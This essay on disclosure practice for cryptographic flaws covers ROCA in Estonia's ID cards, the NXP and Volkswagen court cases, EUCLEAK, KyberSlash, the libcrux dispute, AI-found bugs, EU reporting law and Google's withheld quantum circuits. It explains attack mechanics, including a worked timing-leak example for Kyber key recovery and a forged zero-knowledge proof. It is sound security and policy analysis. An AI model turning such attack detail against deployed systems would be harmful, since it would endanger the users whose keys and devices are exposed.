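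An Infineon representative blamed Gemalto, which made the cards (ERR News, *Paper: ID card producers won't explain delay in informing of security flaw*). The director of Gemalto's Estonian representative claimed to have warned two state agencies on 15 June. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas denied this and pointed out that the contract required a digitally signed written notice (ERR News, *Ratas: Manufacturer didn't notify Estonia of ID card security risk*). The police later sought about €300,000 from Gemalto for failing to pass on the warning (ERR News, *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto*).

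Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) told the public within a week. Its *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017), dated 5 September, puts the number of cards at almost 750,000, all issued since October 2014. Officials also restricted access to the public database of cardholders' keys, which made it harder to collect keys to attack. But the researchers had already taken the keys of about a tenth of citizens from it for their study, and others could have done the same.

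The October local elections went ahead with online voting. Officials argued that breaking one card would cost €80,000, and all of them €60 billion, so nobody could afford large-scale fraud. *Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) argues that the real cost was thousands of times lower. Price was probably the wrong measure anyway. At the speed the researchers reported, factoring 10,000 keys would take around 700,000 core-years, so an attacker would have needed more than 8 million cores to finish in a month. To sign as one particular minister, an attacker would have needed to factor only one key, which about 840 cores could do in a month.

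Replacing 750,000 cards would have taken too long, so engineers wrote an update that switched each card from RSA to elliptic-curve keys. The chip supported both, and the flaw affected only how it generated RSA keys. *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020) describes the work as a race to finish before the researchers published. Cardholders could install the update at home with a card reader. RIA released the software on 25 October and began updating cards in earnest on 31 October, a day after the paper appeared, but immediately ran into technical problems.

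The researchers had first announced part of their findings on 16 October. In RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card* (2017), the police said the announcement gave them no reason to suspend any cards. On 2 November, three days after the full paper came out, the government decided to suspend the certificates at risk. ERR News' *Government to suspend ID card certificates with security risk at midnight* quotes the head of RIA as saying that the flaw was easier to exploit than officials had believed, and that somebody had already released malware to exploit it, though nobody knew whether the malware worked.

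Nearly 40,000 people had updated their cards by that evening. At midnight the next day Estonia suspended the digital functions of the other 760,000 cards. For the first weekend, only about 35,000 people who needed the card for essential work, such as doctors and court officials, could update theirs, according to ID.ee. By 8 December, 327,000 people had updated their cards since the suspension, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), and the others had until the end of March. At the time, officials knew of no case of identity theft.

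### Rebuilding the attack from its announcement

On 16 October the researchers disclosed that the flaw existed, which key sizes it affected and what an attack would cost. They withheld the factoring method for another two weeks to give people time to replace their keys. They also released a free program for checking whether a key came from Infineon's library.

The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange wanted to see how much this revealed. They read the checking program's source code and found its lists of permitted remainders. The three remainders for 37 were 1, 10 and 26, which are the powers of 10 modulo 37. The simplest explanation was that the library generated each secret prime from a power of some number. The title of the coming paper mentioned Coppersmith's attack, which suggested how to exploit this pattern. They worked out the main ideas within a day.

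Bernstein and Lange then guessed that the library used powers of a single number modulo a product of many small primes, and emailed this to the researchers, who confirmed it but revealed nothing more. On 20 October they downloaded a collection of public keys for encrypted email, picked out the keys that the program flagged, and divided each one by 2 × 11 × 37 × 97 × 331. If the remainders for the separate primes had been independent, there would have been up to 72 different results, but they saw only six, all powers of 65537.

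That gave them nearly the whole formula. They chose a smaller modulus, much as Nemec and colleagues had done, and wrote a program that worked on real Infineon keys. Their second version ran 5% to 25% faster than Nemec and colleagues had announced for their own attack. All this took about a week of part-time work.

Bernstein and Lange also delayed publishing. At each stage they posted on Twitter a hash of their notes, which is a short code computed from the text. A hash reveals nothing useful about the text, but anyone who later sees the text can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed when the hash was posted. This let them protect their claim to the result without helping attackers. They published their full account on 5 November, two days after Estonia suspended the cards.

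Bernstein and Lange say that their work was not independent, since the researchers helped them a little by confirming the guess and later pointing out a detail in an earlier paper. Most criminals would have needed more than a week. Still, Bernstein and Lange conclude that, for security purposes, the announcement contained "the critical information in the paper". Estonia was already preparing its update by then, but it saw no reason in the announcement to suspend any cards and suspended them only after the full paper appeared. A government that depends on a flawed product should assume that capable attackers start work on the day of the first announcement.

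The researchers had little choice but to publish the checking program. Infineon's chips were inside other companies' products, so most owners could not tell whether they had one. Among the keys that developers had registered on GitHub, the researchers found 237 generated by the library that an attacker could feasibly factor, and only their owners could replace them. An online checker with hidden code would not have kept the test secret for long, because an attacker could submit slightly altered keys and see which ones it still flagged. Announcing only that "some Infineon keys are weak" would have given attackers less information but left owners with no way to check their keys.

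Attackers may not have needed the announcement. In August 2016 some of the same researchers had published a paper showing that Infineon's keys were visibly non-random. Bernstein and Lange's best guess is that serious attackers found the flaw years earlier and quietly exploited it. They offer no evidence that anyone did, though computing a secret key from a public one leaves no trace on the card.

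The security researcher known as Halvar Flake saw the reconstruction as more evidence against embargoes, and considered partial disclosure even worse. Bernstein (2017) replied that the main problem was Infineon's insecure product, and that the company had also delayed public awareness for nine months. Flake's objection applies better to the first eight months than to the last two weeks, when owners could at least check and replace their keys. Before the announcement, most owners did not know they should.

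### Two companies go to court

Infineon accepted that the researchers would publish, but NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, did not. NXP made the Mifare Classic, a contactless card chip used by the London, Hong Kong and Boston subways and in many building passes. EDRi's *Dutch University sued to stop publishing research on chip technology* (2008) puts its share of the market at 80%.

NXP had kept the design of its Mifare Classic chip secret. In March 2008 researchers led by Bart Jacobs at Radboud University in Nijmegen showed that they could break the chip. They rode the London Underground for free and got into a building, according to Schneier on Security's *Why Being Open about Security Makes Us All Safer* (2008). Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) says it immediately told NXP and the Dutch government about the attack in confidence. In June it sent NXP the paper the group planned to present in October.

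NXP asked a court in Arnhem to block the paper, arguing that criminals would use it to break into buildings and travel without paying. Computable reports that the university had offered to let an arbitrator decide the publication date, but NXP did not accept. On 18 July the judge rejected NXP's request and lifted a temporary ban that had stopped the researchers from speaking about their work.

The ruling relied on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression (EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*). The judge would allow a restriction only for an urgent and obvious threat to society (UVA Security Research Group's *NXP Lawsuit*, 2008). The public also had an interest in learning about the chip's faults so that they could act on them. In the judge's view, any damage to NXP came from making and selling a faulty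 chip, and the university had acted with due care. The paper, "Dismantling MIFARE Classic", appeared in October 2008 as planned.

Volkswagen had more success in England five years later. Many of its cars used Megamos Crypto, a chip in the key that has to identify itself before the engine will start. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues in the Netherlands found a weakness in the chip's secret algorithm. They told EM, the chip's maker, in November 2012 and planned to publish at the USENIX Security conference in August 2013. Volkswagen learned of the paper only on 23 May and went to the High Court.

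On 25 June 2013 Mr Justice Birss barred the researchers from publishing the algorithm until a full trial. York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* describes the order as an interim injunction. The judge's main concern was how they had obtained the algorithm, which they had extracted from Tango Programmer, a €1,000 product for making car keys. Its makers had probably acquired the algorithm improperly, and the judge thought the researchers should have realized this. The order limited their freedom of speech, but he gave more weight to the security of millions of cars.

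Birss also criticized them for refusing to wait longer, and called their talk of responsible disclosure a "self-justification". That was harsh, because they had given nine months' notice when about six was usual for hardware. The judge described responsible disclosure as telling the manufacturer in advance, but did not mention the agreed deadline, which is what gives a manufacturer a reason to act.

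Volkswagen had one fair complaint. The legal commentary *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013) notes that the researchers had approached the owner of the confidential information but did not talk to the carmaker until much closer to the conference. The court accepted that Volkswagen's late discovery was not their fault. Estonia had the same problem in 2017, when the warning reached the chipmaker in February but the government only in August. Researchers who break a chip can't rely on its maker to tell the companies and governments that use it, so they should ask early who those customers are and warn the largest themselves.

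The paper appeared at USENIX Security in August 2015, two years late, after the two sides agreed to remove one sentence. In the meantime, the ban did little to stop well-equipped thieves, because anyone could still buy Tango Programmer and study it as the researchers had, or pay a laboratory about €50,000 to extract the algorithm from the chip.

Neither judge held a full trial, so these cases don't settle the law in either country. The Dutch judge considered whether the article or the chip was responsible for the harm, while the English judge considered whether the researchers had a right to the information. A team that works out a secret algorithm from the chip itself is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that takes it from somebody else's software, even if the two papers would help a thief equally.

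### What an embargo can achieve for hardware

After the Arnhem ruling, an NXP director complained to a news agency that the paper would appear before the company had time to take extra security measures (DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008)). NXP had known about the flaw for four months and would have three more before publication. Seven months is far too short to replace the cards and readers of several cities' transport systems, as is any embargo researchers would plausibly accept. If publication has to wait until the hardware is gone, the maker of a widely used chip can postpone publication almost indefinitely by continuing to sell it.

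An embargo can give the maker time to stop producing flawed chips, and a customer who is told early can change its next order even if it can do nothing about cards already issued. Infineon learned of ROCA in February 2017, but Estonia says it was not told until 30 August. Estonia issued vulnerable cards throughout those seven months, and even after the warning it needed until late October to switch to safe ones.

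The other use is to prepare a workaround. Estonia released its update exactly eight weeks after the researchers' email. If it had heard in February and worked as fast, it could have had the software ready in the spring and updated most cards well before the October elections. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) credits the country's remote update system and the alternative cryptography already on the card. Other countries with the same chip had to revoke their certificates.

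Not every device had such an alternative. Many laptops contain a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that stores keys and helps detect tampering. The researchers tested 41 laptop models and found vulnerable chips in about a quarter. The manufacturer permanently installs one of the chip's main keys, so an organization that depends on that key may have to replace the whole laptop. A longer embargo would have helped these owners little, because it would also have kept them from learning that they needed to buy replacements.

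The length of an embargo should therefore depend more on how long a workaround takes than on how long the hardware lasts. Once a workaround exists, or clearly never will, owners gain more from knowing about the flaw than from secrecy. A transport company can look for cloned cards in its central records, and the owner of a car with a weak immobilizer can buy a steering lock. Two more years of silence about Megamos Crypto could help future buyers if carmakers switched to a better chip, but the cars already sold kept the old one.

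Another flaw in Infineon's chips became public in September 2024, when Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, a side-channel attack on Infineon's code for elliptic-curve signatures. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations. An attacker who borrowed a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to accounts, could open it, measure its electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes and compute a secret key. Roche told Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, in April, and from May Yubico shipped new devices with its own code in place of Infineon's. Roche published the attack in full about four and a half months after warning Yubico.

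Nobody can update the software on a YubiKey after it is sold. The embargo protected people who bought one that summer after the change. Existing owners learned in September that they should keep theirs away from strangers or buy a new one, and a longer embargo would only have delayed that advice.

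## KyberSlash and libcrux: flaws in cryptographic libraries

A flaw in a software library is much easier to repair than a flaw in a chip. A cryptographic library is code for tasks such as encrypting and signing that other programmers build into their products. Its developers can often correct a mistake in an afternoon, but users stay exposed until the products that copied the code adopt the correction. The developers of an open-source library seldom know which products those are. They also work in public, so a correction can reveal the flaw before any product has the fix.

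Choosing a norm is even harder when the library implements a scheme that is still under review, as Kyber was in late 2023. NIST had chosen Kyber in July 2022 and published a draft standard in August 2023, under the name ML-KEM, but did not finalize it until August 2024. By late 2023, Chrome and Signal were already using Kyber, both in a hybrid with a conventional key exchange.

### How a division can leak a key

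Kyber does arithmetic with whole numbers modulo 3329. To decrypt a message, a device computes 256 such numbers and rounds each to a bit. The official reference code rounded by dividing by 3329. Processors take longer over some divisions than others, and here the number they divide depends on the secret key.

A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, usually replaces division by a fixed number with a multiplication that always takes the same time, so programmers had some reason to think such divisions were safe. But *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the common compiler GCC produces real divisions when a developer asks for the smallest possible program, as developers of small devices often do.

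An attacker exploits this by sending the device specially made ciphertexts and timing its responses. On a Raspberry Pi 2, a division takes about 20 processor cycles longer once the number being divided reaches 3329. For one of the ciphertexts that Bernstein and colleagues describe, one of the 256 numbers equals 208 − 72*s*, where *s* is a single coefficient of the secret key, between −3 and 3. If *s* is 3, the result is −8, which wraps around to 3321. Otherwise it lies between 64 and 424. The code doubles the number and adds 1664 before dividing, which turns 3321 into 8306 and the other values into at most 2512, so the division is slow only if *s* is 3.

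A slow response therefore means that *s* is 3. The attacker replaces 72 with other values to distinguish the remaining possibilities, and repeats the process for all 512 coefficients of the smallest Kyber key. Real timings are noisy, so the attack needs many measurements. It recovered the full key in all ten experiments, each lasting two to four hours.

Kyber's code also divided by 3329 when it compressed a ciphertext. The timing of this division could leak secret information, although it had looked harmless because ciphertexts are public. After decrypting a message, a device encrypts it again and compares the result with the ciphertext it received, to catch manipulated ones. The attacker never sees this second ciphertext, but the time the device takes to compress it can reveal whether a manipulated ciphertext decrypted as the attacker hoped. On a Cortex-M4, a small processor common in embedded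 devices, Bernstein and colleagues recovered a medium-sized Kyber key in about four minutes.

Both attacks require the device to decrypt thousands of chosen ciphertexts with the same key. A device that keeps one key for a long time may allow that. A web browser normally creates a new key for each connection, so an attacker would get far fewer decryptions under any one key.

### A patch two weeks before the warning

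Goutam Tamvada, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Franziskus Kiefer of the company Cryspen found the first flaw, and the Kyber team heard of it privately. On 1 December 2023 the team changed its public code to replace a division by 3329 with a multiplication by 80,635, after which the code drops the last 28 binary digits of the result. This gives the same answer because 80,635 is 2^28 divided by 3329, rounded to a whole number. The public warning that the old code could leak secrets came about two weeks later.

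Until then this was a silent patch, a security fix that developers release without identifying it as one. Silent patches protect people who install every update promptly, but give everyone else no reason to hurry. This one also hid the flaw poorly, since an expert could have guessed why somebody had removed a division from Kyber's decryption code. The Rust programming language project avoids this gap by reviewing security fixes in private and adding them to the public code on the day it announces the flaw, according to its *Security policy*.

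Prasanna Ravi and Matthias Kannwischer found the second flaw while developing an attack on the first. Several libraries whose developers had just fixed the decryption code still had the division in their compression code. Ravi announced the flaw on pqc-forum on 30 December, the day the Kyber team patched its own code, in *New Vulnerability Announcement on Variable Time Kyber Implementations* (2023). Peter Schwabe, one of Kyber's designers, had helped Ravi and Kannwischer contact several other projects, but Ravi could only hope that those projects would release patches soon.

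Less than two hours later, Daniel Bernstein posted a program that exploited the first flaw and had recovered a complete key in two of three trials. According to Kudelski Security, he also suggested the names now used for the flaws, KyberSlash1 and KyberSlash2.

Bernstein and colleagues say that they and the Kyber team agreed to publicize the flaws immediately. Few products used the affected code yet, but many more would once NIST finished the standard, so they thought waiting could do much more harm. That account fits the second flaw better than the first, given the two weeks of silence in December. In effect, they followed the norm for candidate schemes, with a short private notice to the reference code's maintainers.

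They probably chose correctly, though they may have overstated the danger of waiting. A 90-day embargo on the second flaw would have ended in March 2024, several months before the final standard. But dozens of developers would have had to keep the secret while the patch for the first flaw was public. Openness also helped directly, because work on the first flaw led Ravi and Kannwischer to the second.

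Other maintainers responded at very different speeds. Nadim Kobeissi of the firm Symbolic Software patched his Kyber library two and a half hours after Ravi's announcement. Kudelski Security reported a fix on 16 January, 17 days after the announcement, for a library that a student had written for a master's project. The company no longer maintained the library and apologized for forgetting to say so. Bernstein and colleagues list twelve libraries that received patches from December 2023 onwards, including some from Amazon and Cloudflare, but did not check which of them an attacker could have exploited.

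Some libraries may never get a fix, and users of an abandoned one have to switch to another. Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-x5j2-g63m-f8g4 pqc_kyber* marks every version of one Rust library up to 0.7.1 as vulnerable. The same kind of secret-dependent division recurred in another Rust library's code for ML-DSA, one of NIST's signature standards, according to Project Eleven.

### Thirteen flaws in a verified library

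Two years after reporting KyberSlash1, Cryspen received reports of vulnerabilities in its own library, libcrux. The library contains code that the company has formally verified, which means that a computer has checked a proof that the code matches a mathematical specification. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new, in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine of the thirteen were in code without proofs, and four were in the specifications and proofs.

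The best documented of the nine flaws is in hpke-rs, which encrypts each message with a number called a nonce that it must never use twice with the same key. The library derived the nonce from a 32-bit counter, which returned to zero after 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) messages without raising an error. Nonces then repeated, and an attacker could decrypt messages or forge new ones. Another flaw let an attacker force a shared secret to be zero by supplying a malformed public key.

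The four errors in specifications and proofs put nobody at immediate risk. One proof contained the false claim that numbers as large as 4095 fit into a single bit, and nobody noticed because the build system skipped that proof by default. One specification converted a compressed zero to 832 instead of 0, but the program did the conversion correctly. An attacker gains nothing from a wrong proof about a correct program, so Kobeissi could publish these errors as freely as a flaw in a candidate scheme. Disclosing flaws in the unverified code required more care, because Signal's software and OpenMLS, a library for encrypted group messaging, depended on hpke-rs.

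Cryspen learned of the first flaws at most two days before Kobeissi published his paper, through pull requests (proposed changes) that anyone watching its repositories could also read. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) says the firm identified four flaws on 3 and 4 February and submitted fixes in those pull requests. The paper is dated 5 February, and ePrint received it the same day.

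Later findings came with even less warning. On 12 February, Bhargavan, by then Cryspen's chief research scientist, wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", appeared in response the same day and described three errors in specifications and proofs. The running code was correct, but the proofs did not establish that. In March, Symbolic Software published five more flaws, mostly in Cryspen's software for securing web connections. Cryspen had declined the firm's offer to send fixes on the day of publication.

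### Two accounts of the dispute

Cryspen closed the four pull requests and blocked Symbolic Software from its GitHub pages. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) reports that Cryspen called the disclosures "irresponsible", said they put the community at risk, and complained that it had too little time to fix the flaws. Symbolic Software replies that each of its first four reports came with a tested fix, and that the block prevented it from submitting a fifth. It also says that Cryspen copied the fixes four days after closing the pull requests.

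Cryspen's public reply was milder. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) points out that libcrux is a young, pre-release library and that its documentation explains which parts have proofs. He asks people who find vulnerabilities to report them by email and to be patient while the company investigates. Cryspen had begun clarifying its reporting policy only that week, so its instructions may not have been clear when Kobeissi opened his pull requests. Amazon gives clearer instructions for its AWS-LC library. In an advisory from March 2026, reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), Amazon asks people not to report security flaws in public and thanks a researcher for coordinating with the company.

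In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same input on different machines. Symbolic Software says Cryspen fixed this without announcing it, and that an outside developer filed the only security advisory. Bhargavan later admitted to introducing the bug. Kobeissi had reason to fear that a private report would lead to another silent patch, but he could have prevented that by setting a publication date.

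The next argument was over RustSec, a database of security advisories for software written in Rust. Developers can run a tool that checks their libraries against it, so an unlisted flaw is easy to overlook. Kobeissi asked RustSec to list the counter flaw and another flaw that let attackers crash a program. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a maintainer closed both requests without giving a technical reason, and RustSec then blocked Kobeissi. In March the same maintainer accepted Cryspen's own advisories within an hour, with the severity ratings Kobeissi had proposed. The blog openly supports Kobeissi, though it also mentions that a message banning him cited harassment.

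The accepted advisory, RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), rates the counter flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The copy in the OSV database, *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), gives 5 February as the publication date, but this seems to be the date of the original disclosure. Symbolic Software was still complaining on 7 March that RustSec had no advisories for the worst flaws, and the entry was last edited on 24 March. Developers who relied on RustSec therefore went without a warning for one to two months.

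Cryspen had posted its own advisory, titled "Bug fixes", on 13 February. The version in GCVE, last modified on 25 March, credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the problems.

The rating makes the counter flaw sound more urgent than it was for most users. A program sending a thousand messages a second in a single encryption session would need about 50 days to exhaust the counter. Programs that set up a new session for each message were unaffected. The missing advisory still mattered, because developers can't work out whether a flaw affects them unless somebody tells them about it.

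Both sides could have served users better. Cryspen merged fixes within days once it decided to act, so Kobeissi would have lost little by first sending a private email with a deadline of a week or two. Cryspen closed the public pull requests, which left known flaws unfixed for several days while the details were public. Symbolic Software (2026) released a competing library in May, so each side now has a commercial reason to criticize the other. This doesn't affect the technical findings, which anyone can check against the code.

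How serious a library's flaw is can also depend on the programs that use it. In January 2026 Jake Ginesin publicly reported that libgcrypt, the library behind GnuPG, accepted some signatures in more than one encoding. GnuPG asks for private reports of "severe" problems. In *libgcrypt P256 signature malleability via weak DER enforcement*, Ginesin (2026) explained that he reserved that word for forged signatures and stolen keys. The next day he announced that he had built a working exploit against important software that used the library, and moved the discussion to GnuPG's private address, but the original report was already public. Finders who aren't sure how other programs use a library should probably report flaws privately first, since they can publish later.

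### When AI finds the bugs

AI models have made such reports far more common. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the attack on HAWK, also found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries. These were programming mistakes and did not affect the underlying algorithms. The company says it followed responsible disclosure procedures in its cryptographic research, but it didn't say in its July announcement when it told the maintainers or how long it gave them.

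Anthropic also says that people are struggling to check and repair flaws as fast as models find them. It has a commercial interest in presenting its models as powerful, but smaller projects report something similar. In August 2026 a researcher described on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) how AI agents had searched open-source Rust software for flaws. The researcher confirmed 63 findings by triggering them in running programs and sent maintainers 71 reports. Maintainers had fixed or otherwise resolved 33 of the 71, though some reports may have been recent.

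RustSec's advisory numbers give a rough idea of the volume. The hpke-rs advisory, accepted in March, is number 71 for 2026. By 29 November the numbers had passed 620, and that day's entries included an arithmetic bug in curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve cryptography library. The average had risen from about six advisories a week to about fifteen. AI may not have found most of them, and many concern minor problems, but someone has to assess each one.

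A finder with an AI model can produce reports much faster than a volunteer maintainer can read them. If the finder sends fifty at once and sets a 90-day deadline for each, the maintainer may miss deadlines through no fault of their own. Finders can help by checking each flaw first, supplying a tested fix and sending the most serious reports before the rest. Extending every deadline would be riskier, because an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaws.

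AI also makes embargoes easier to break. Madhavapeddy (2026), who maintains open-source software, wrote in August that AI agents can now build an exploit from only a rumour of a bug. Bernstein and Lange, who are leading experts, needed about a week to reconstruct the ROCA attack from its announcement. If an agent can do similar work for anyone, a silent patch or a public pull request reveals almost as much as a full paper. Madhavapeddy's evidence is one maintainer's experience, but it is a good reason to keep fixes private until release day and to avoid announcing that a secret flaw exists.

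The problem may no longer be limited to programming mistakes. In July, Anthropic said its mathematical attacks affected no production systems. But *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that on 2 December the US government said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some deployed cryptography. The government did not specify which cryptography.

### What European law requires

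Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The duty covers hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

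The Act imposes lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", which are organizations, such as foundations, that provide lasting support for open-source software meant for commercial use. Stewards must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they are involved in developing the software. Volunteers who only contribute code and researchers who find flaws have no reporting duty.

The Act would probably not have required a report about KyberSlash or the libcrux flaws, because there is no public evidence that attackers exploited them. The Act also sets no deadline for publishing flaws that researchers find in good faith. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component, including an open-source library, will have to tell whoever maintains it and share any fix it has developed. This should help maintainers who currently learn of flaws late, but it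 will also send them more reports.

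## Google's quantum circuits: withholding an attack on cryptography in universal use

When a library has a flaw, its maintainer can fix it, but a broken mathematical algorithm has to be replaced. If the whole internet uses the algorithm, replacing it takes years, and no single organization is in charge of the switch. Researchers who break such an algorithm have no vendor to warn, and a 90-day disclosure deadline passes long before users are safe.

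### SHA-1: everything except the generator

Many programs identify a file by its hash. Someone who can make two different files with the same hash, known as a collision, can get a harmless contract signed and then swap in a harmful one. On 23 February 2017, Google and CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam, announced the first collision for SHA-1, a hash function in use for more than 20 years.

In *Announcing the first SHA1 collision*, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017) report that finding the collision took about 2^63 SHA-1 computations, which used 6,500 years of CPU time and 110 years of GPU time. This was still more than 100,000 times faster than brute force.

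The team immediately published two colliding PDFs, a detailed account of its method and a free tool for detecting such files. The team withheld only a program that would let anyone turn two images of their choice into a pair of colliding PDFs, and released it after 90 days. According to CWI's *Industry deprecation proved to be too slow*, the program reused the team's own collision, so users would not need to repeat the huge computation.

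The 90 days probably gave limited protection. The two PDFs already contained the collision, and a programmer who knew the file format well could have written a similar generator. The industry also could not abandon SHA-1 in three months. Marc Stevens had described the attack in theory in 2013, and Google's Chrome team had announced in 2014 that it would phase SHA-1 out, but many companies still used it. The researchers hoped a real collision would convince those companies to stop.

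*We Have Broken SHA-1 in Practice*, the researchers' list of questions and answers, says that even the two PDFs did some damage. They corrupted the Subversion repository that stored the code of WebKit, a browser engine, and in some cases this blocked further changes. The researchers knew of no deliberate abuse. Nobody could repair SHA-1, but a private warning might have given the developers of Subversion time to make their program reject such files.

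### A smaller quantum computer would be enough

Google faced a similar choice in 2026 over elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web connections, messaging apps and most cryptocurrencies. A user's secret key is a number, and the public key is the point on a curve reached by adding a fixed starting point to itself that many times. With 256-bit keys, no ordinary computer can feasibly work out the secret key from the public key. In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer do it, but nobody has built one.

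*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduced the estimated size of that machine. The paper measures the attack in logical qubits and Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit of quantum memory made of hundreds of physical qubits. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, and these gates account for most of the running time. One version of the attack needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates.

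Earlier designs had reduced one resource by using more of the other. A 2023 design by Daniel Litinski used about 200 million gates but more than twice as many qubits as Google's smaller version. A more recent one by Clémence Chevignard and co-authors needed only 1,100 qubits but over 100 billion gates.

Babbush and colleagues calculate that a superconducting machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run the attack in 18 to 23 minutes. Half the work doesn't depend on the victim's key, so an attacker could do it in advance and finish the rest in about nine minutes. A Bitcoin payment reveals the payer's public key and then waits ten minutes on average before it enters the permanent record, so a thief could sometimes compute the private key in time to redirect the payment. Ivezic (2026), in *Google Quantum AI Achieves 10x Reduction in Resources to Break Bitcoin’s Cryptography*, puts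 the chance of success at roughly 41%, but adds that the machine would need about 500 times as many qubits as the largest yet demonstrated.

Google published its earlier quantum attacks on RSA in full, but this time it withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of gates. Babbush and colleagues argue that detailed instructions could now help criminals or hostile states, and that attacks on elliptic curves should be treated like hardware flaws and other problems that take so long to repair that their finders often delay publication. But they also wanted people to know what resources an attack would need, since people who overestimate them may put off switching to post-quantum cryptography. They published a proof alongside the figures because unsupported claims could themselves damage confidence in a cryptocurrency.

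Google consulted the US government before publishing its paper, according to the announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026). The paper's co-authors included Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation and Dan Boneh of Stanford University. The announcement also names the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase as working on responsible approaches, but does not specify whether Coinbase advised Google on what to withhold. Google urged other research teams to follow its example. It did not announce a date for releasing the circuits, so this was not coordinated disclosure in the usual sense.

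### What the zero-knowledge proof showed

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the total. Someone who runs it on 2 and 3 can produce a proof that the program ran correctly and the total was 5. Anyone can check the proof, but nobody can tell from it whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

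In Google's case, the secret was a circuit for adding two points on secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. Google ran a public program on it that performed four tasks:

1. It computed a hash of the circuit. Google published the hash, which committed it to that particular circuit.
2. It derived 9,024 test inputs from the circuit itself, so that Google could not choose easy ones.
3. It simulated the circuit on each input and checked the answer. An ordinary computer can do this because the circuit performs an ordinary calculation, which a quantum computer would apply to many values at once.
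4. It counted the qubits and gates and confirmed that they were within the limits Google claimed.

A circuit that gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with probability at most 0.99^9024, or about 2^−130. An error rate of 1% is acceptable because it makes Shor's algorithm fail at most 1% of the time.

The proof covers only the addition of two points, which is the most expensive step of the attack. Google's smaller circuit does this with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. The full attack repeats the step 28 times and needs about 200,000 more gates each time to look up precomputed points:

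28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2^16) ≈ 81 million

This is well below the 90 million that Google claims. The lookups also add 16 qubits, for a total of 1,191. The formula comes from published research, and readers have to accept it separately from the proof.

Babbush and colleagues point out that the proof itself relies on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge it.

### A forgery that looked better

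About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits published a proof it had forged without a quantum computer. The proof was for a circuit that seemed to need only 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and Google's original verification code accepted it.

Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits found mistakes in the program that checked the secret circuit. The program did not confirm that every instruction was valid, so Ryan could use an invalid one that made the program run a Toffoli gate without counting it. His circuit actually used almost six million of these gates. The program also let a gate use the same qubit for its inputs and its output, which allowed Ryan to reset the qubit to zero. A real quantum computer can't reset a qubit with a Toffoli gate, because its gates have to be reversible.

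Google patched the program, and Babbush and colleagues posted a revised paper with new proofs on 15 April. The forgery showed that for two weeks the proof had been weaker evidence than it seemed, because anyone could have produced one like it without a real circuit, though it did not show that Google's circuits were wrong. If Google had published the circuits, other researchers could have tested them with their own software, and a bug in Google's program would have mattered much less.

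Ryan could find the mistakes only because Google had published the program and clear instructions for using it. Trail of Bits also argues that a zero-knowledge proof can show that a fix is urgent but can't replace eventual disclosure, since defenders use the technical details too.

### Keeping secrets about a machine that does not exist

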